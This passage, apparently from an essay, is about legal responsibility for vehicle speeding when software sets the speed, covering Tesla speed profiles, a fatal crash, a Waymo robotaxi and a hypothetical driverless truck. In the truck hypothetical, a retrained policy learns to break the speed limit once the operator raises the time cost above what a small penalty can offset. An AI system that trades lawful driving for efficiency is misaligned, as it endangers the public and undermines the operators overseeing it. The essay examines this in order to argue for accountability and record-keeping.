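In a reward function, the pedal's resistance would be a small penalty for speeding, which the driver can choose to accept. The European Commission states that the driver "is always in full control of the driving speed". That principle suits a system that assists a person, but it gives no guidance for a driverless truck, where the software has to decide when an exception to the speed limit is justified.

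### Responsibility for the setting

For cars with a driver, the official position is that the driver is fully responsible for the driving and for obeying traffic law. NHTSA said this when it contacted Tesla about its Mad Max mode, Claims Journal reported. Tesla takes the same position in its manual: "You are driving Model S at all times."

This is most convincing when the driver directly causes the speeding. In June 2026, a Tesla struck and killed a woman in her home in Texas. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reports federal investigators' preliminary findings that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding the system, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. The victim's family is suing both him and Tesla for negligence, so a court may still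 have to consider Tesla's role.

The answer is less convincing when the software picks the speed. A driver who selects Hurry knows that the car will drive faster but not by how much, because Tesla defines the profile and can change it with an update. The driver can still brake, and so shares responsibility for any speeding they notice. But only the developer can decide whether to offer a setting that breaks the law.

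A robotaxi has no driver to share the responsibility. After the traffic break in California, Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* noted that there was "no driver to cite". Waymo both develops the software and operates the cars, so it is at least clear which company made the decision.

The truck's developer and its operator may be different companies. Suppose the developer uses the earlier linear penalty of 1 cent, which holds the truck at 80 km/h when the driver costs 50 euros an hour. A year later the operator enters its true cost of 70 euros and retrains the policy, and the truck starts to speed. The operator never asked for speeding, and the penalty had worked in all of the developer's tests.

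It is probably fairest to assign responsibility according to control and knowledge. The developer knows, or can calculate, that this penalty fails above about 57 euros an hour, and should therefore either block speeds above the limit or tell the operator the range in which the penalty works. An operator who then goes outside the stated range, or who lowers the penalty to save time, would be responsible for the result.

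Such a rule requires records of who changed which setting. EU law already requires a modest version of this for speed assistance: manufacturers must report the share of driving time or distance with the system switched off, and the share with the driver overriding the limit (European Union, 2023). With the same figures for each speed profile, a regulator could see how often drivers choose a setting that exceeds the limit, and how far above it the software then goes.
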